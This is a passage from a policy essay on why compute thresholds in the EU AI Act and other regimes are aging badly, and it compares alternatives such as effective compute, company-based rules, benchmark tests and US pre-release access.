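The research group Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, argues that updating the thresholds is harder than lowering a number on a schedule, because the ways of making a model more capable have changed. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90–99% of all training compute. Developers now get large gains from other stages, some of which the thresholds count badly or leave out.

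Reasoning training is the clearest case of a model improving greatly with little extra compute. It rewards a model for solving problems step by step, and the finished model can spend longer thinking about each answer. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o this extra training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training.

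OpenAI has not published the figures, so that estimate is a guess. But the scores are public, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved in a similar way. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The EU counts reasoning training toward its compute threshold but gives every operation the same weight. A developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 10% of that amount for reasoning, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If another company did the reasoning training, the compute it used would be far below the one-third limit in the Commission's guidelines, so that company would not become the model's provider.

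Distillation causes a different problem, since the student model gets its abilities from a teacher whose training compute usually doesn't count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use and sell a student trained with a tenth as much. New York's original bill addressed this with a clause on distilled models, although its $5 million condition would have exempted cheap ones.

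The thresholds also leave out abilities gained after training. A user can get better answers from the same model by letting it think for longer or connecting it to a web browser or a program that runs code. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a general model much better at programming by giving it tools. This resembles the security camera that gains a search function, because the developer can add abilities without passing any compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII, but it would have to notice the change and decide to act.

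The article comes from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments set the thresholds because they cover models it trains. Still, the article does not call for abolishing the thresholds. It predicts that the developers that spend the most on compute will keep producing the most capable models.

### The Commission's slow review

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law, as it can for the list of high-risk uses.

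Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that critics already considered the threshold outdated, before the Commission could enforce the rules. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and including a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption in exceptional cases, so these experts may have wanted an easier route for the growing number of ordinary models above the threshold.

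The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026, its internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The list gave a lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That is a pity, because those criteria are the Act's main way of reaching capable models that use little compute.

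Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to exceed the limit. The Commission appears not to have changed the threshold since enforcement began in August. If so, at least 16 months have passed since the July 2025 report without an update, and the rule has come to cover more models over that time without a vote to extend it.

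The direction of the change is also in dispute. France and Germany's proposal to raise the threshold would free developers of mid-range models from obligations, but more of the efficient models would have to be identified individually. Lowering the threshold to catch those models would also bring in many more harmless ones. A delegated act can move the threshold quickly, but no move can both exclude more harmless models and include more efficient ones.

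### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept most of these weaknesses but still defend the thresholds. They argue that regulators need an easy way to decide which models to examine, and that compute is the best available measure. Compute generally rises with a model's ability, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. An outsider, such as a cloud company, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold spares small developers.

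They think passing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and that the results, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards the model finally needs. A false positive then leads to some unnecessary testing. They allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler consider the EU's rules mostly consistent with their approach. But a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations immediately comes under all the duties for systemic risk, including the duty to reduce those risks, unless its provider successfully argues that it is an exception. As more unremarkable models pass the threshold, the EU will have to rely more on these rebuttals to identify which models pose systemic risk, which Heim and Koessler would determine by testing.

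Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, doubts that compute is even a good filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will soon be obsolete. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, beat Falcon 180B, released a year earlier by a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. By the formula above, training Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24, over five times as much.

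Hooker recommends thresholds that move as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant challenges but takes too little account of what a threshold is for. A filter can rank two models wrongly and still be useful if it nearly always catches the most dangerous ones. Both models in the example were below the 10^25 threshold, so they show that compute is a poor guide to which of two modest models is better, but they are weaker evidence about the frontier, where the leading developers use the best methods and the most compute.

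Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has aged less well than the EU's broader count, which they called impractical. They gave this advice partly because later training usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Epoch AI later reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A threshold limited to pre-training would by then have left out the fastest-growing part of training compute.

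Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better training methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would count as 2.7 × 10^26. This would correct the drift in the earlier example, but regulators and developers would have to agree on the rate of progress, which differs between tasks.

### Regulating the company instead

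A law could avoid counting operations by covering developers rather than individual models. Epoch AI briefly suggests this as a way around disputes over what counts as training compute. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for it in detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose covering companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that many risks come from how a company works, including how it secures its models and uses them internally before release, and that a rule about one finished model may miss these risks.

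If a company spends $2 billion a year and releases five models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU's presumption applies to none of them. A spending rule would cover the company however it divided its compute, even if reasoning training or distillation replaced pre-training. The rule would also cover a teacher model that the company never sells.

A threshold based on company spending would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, which becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. A developer could also move its research to a separate firm to stay under the threshold, so the law would need to add up the spending of related companies, as SB 53 does with revenue. A fixed threshold would also become outdated if AI companies keep growing, because a rule meant for a handful of them could cover dozens. The regulator would still have to decide which of a covered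 company's models need testing, so the approach mostly postpones the problem of classifying models.

SB 53 already mixes the two approaches, and California may move further towards regulating companies. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The cap would depend on how a company uses its models, regardless of their size. Standards for all companies would cover dangerous models trained with little compute, but they could also subject a two-person startup to rules designed for OpenAI.

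### Testing capabilities directly

A law could test capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy, for instance by checking whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Heim and Koessler agree that such tests are a better guide to risk, but the tests come too late to serve as a first filter because they cannot be run until the model exists. A government needs a measure that is available before training if it wants to know that a large run is planned, or wants the developer to protect the weights from theft during training.

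The result also depends on the test conditions. A model may fail a task when it has to answer at once and pass when it has an hour and a web browser. A legal test would have to specify the tools, the time and the number of attempts, or leave those choices to the developer, which might prefer a low score.

Benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models, have aged even faster than compute thresholds. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguished between the best models.

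A saturated benchmark could still work as a legal threshold. If a law had covered any model that solves half of Tier 4, it would correctly have covered no models when the benchmark launched and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Over time, cheaper models would also pass, and the law would become over-inclusive, like a fixed compute threshold. But all these models would have the ability that legislators meant to regulate.

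Other benchmarks have flaws that would do more damage to a legal test. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and that many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model might therefore score high because it had memorized answers or low because the checks were faulty, so a statute that named this benchmark would have misclassified models in both directions.

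Regulators could keep their test problems secret and replace them regularly, but this would require more staff and give developers less certainty. The EU AI Act refers to "appropriate technical tools", including benchmarks, without naming any. This lets the Commission drop an outdated benchmark without amending the law, but a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations cannot look up a score that would classify it as having systemic risk.

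### Federal access before release

The US government has gone furthest towards relying on officials' judgement. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the government imposed its brief export restrictions on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

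Officials have published little about how the AI testing framework operates. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore still cannot predict when officials will ask for early access.

This kind of judgement does not become outdated the way a numerical threshold does. Officials can consider reasoning training, tools and the latest test results for each model. In June they acted within weeks, while the Commission was still reviewing its threshold. But outsiders have no stated criterion for checking a decision. If the government examined one company's model and ignored a rival's equally capable one, the public could not tell that this had happened, or whether the reason was technical or political.

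The framework also starts late, because it requests access 30 days before release, when the developer has finished most of the training and may already be using the model internally. Biden's order required developers to report large training runs while they were still planning them, until Trump revoked the order.
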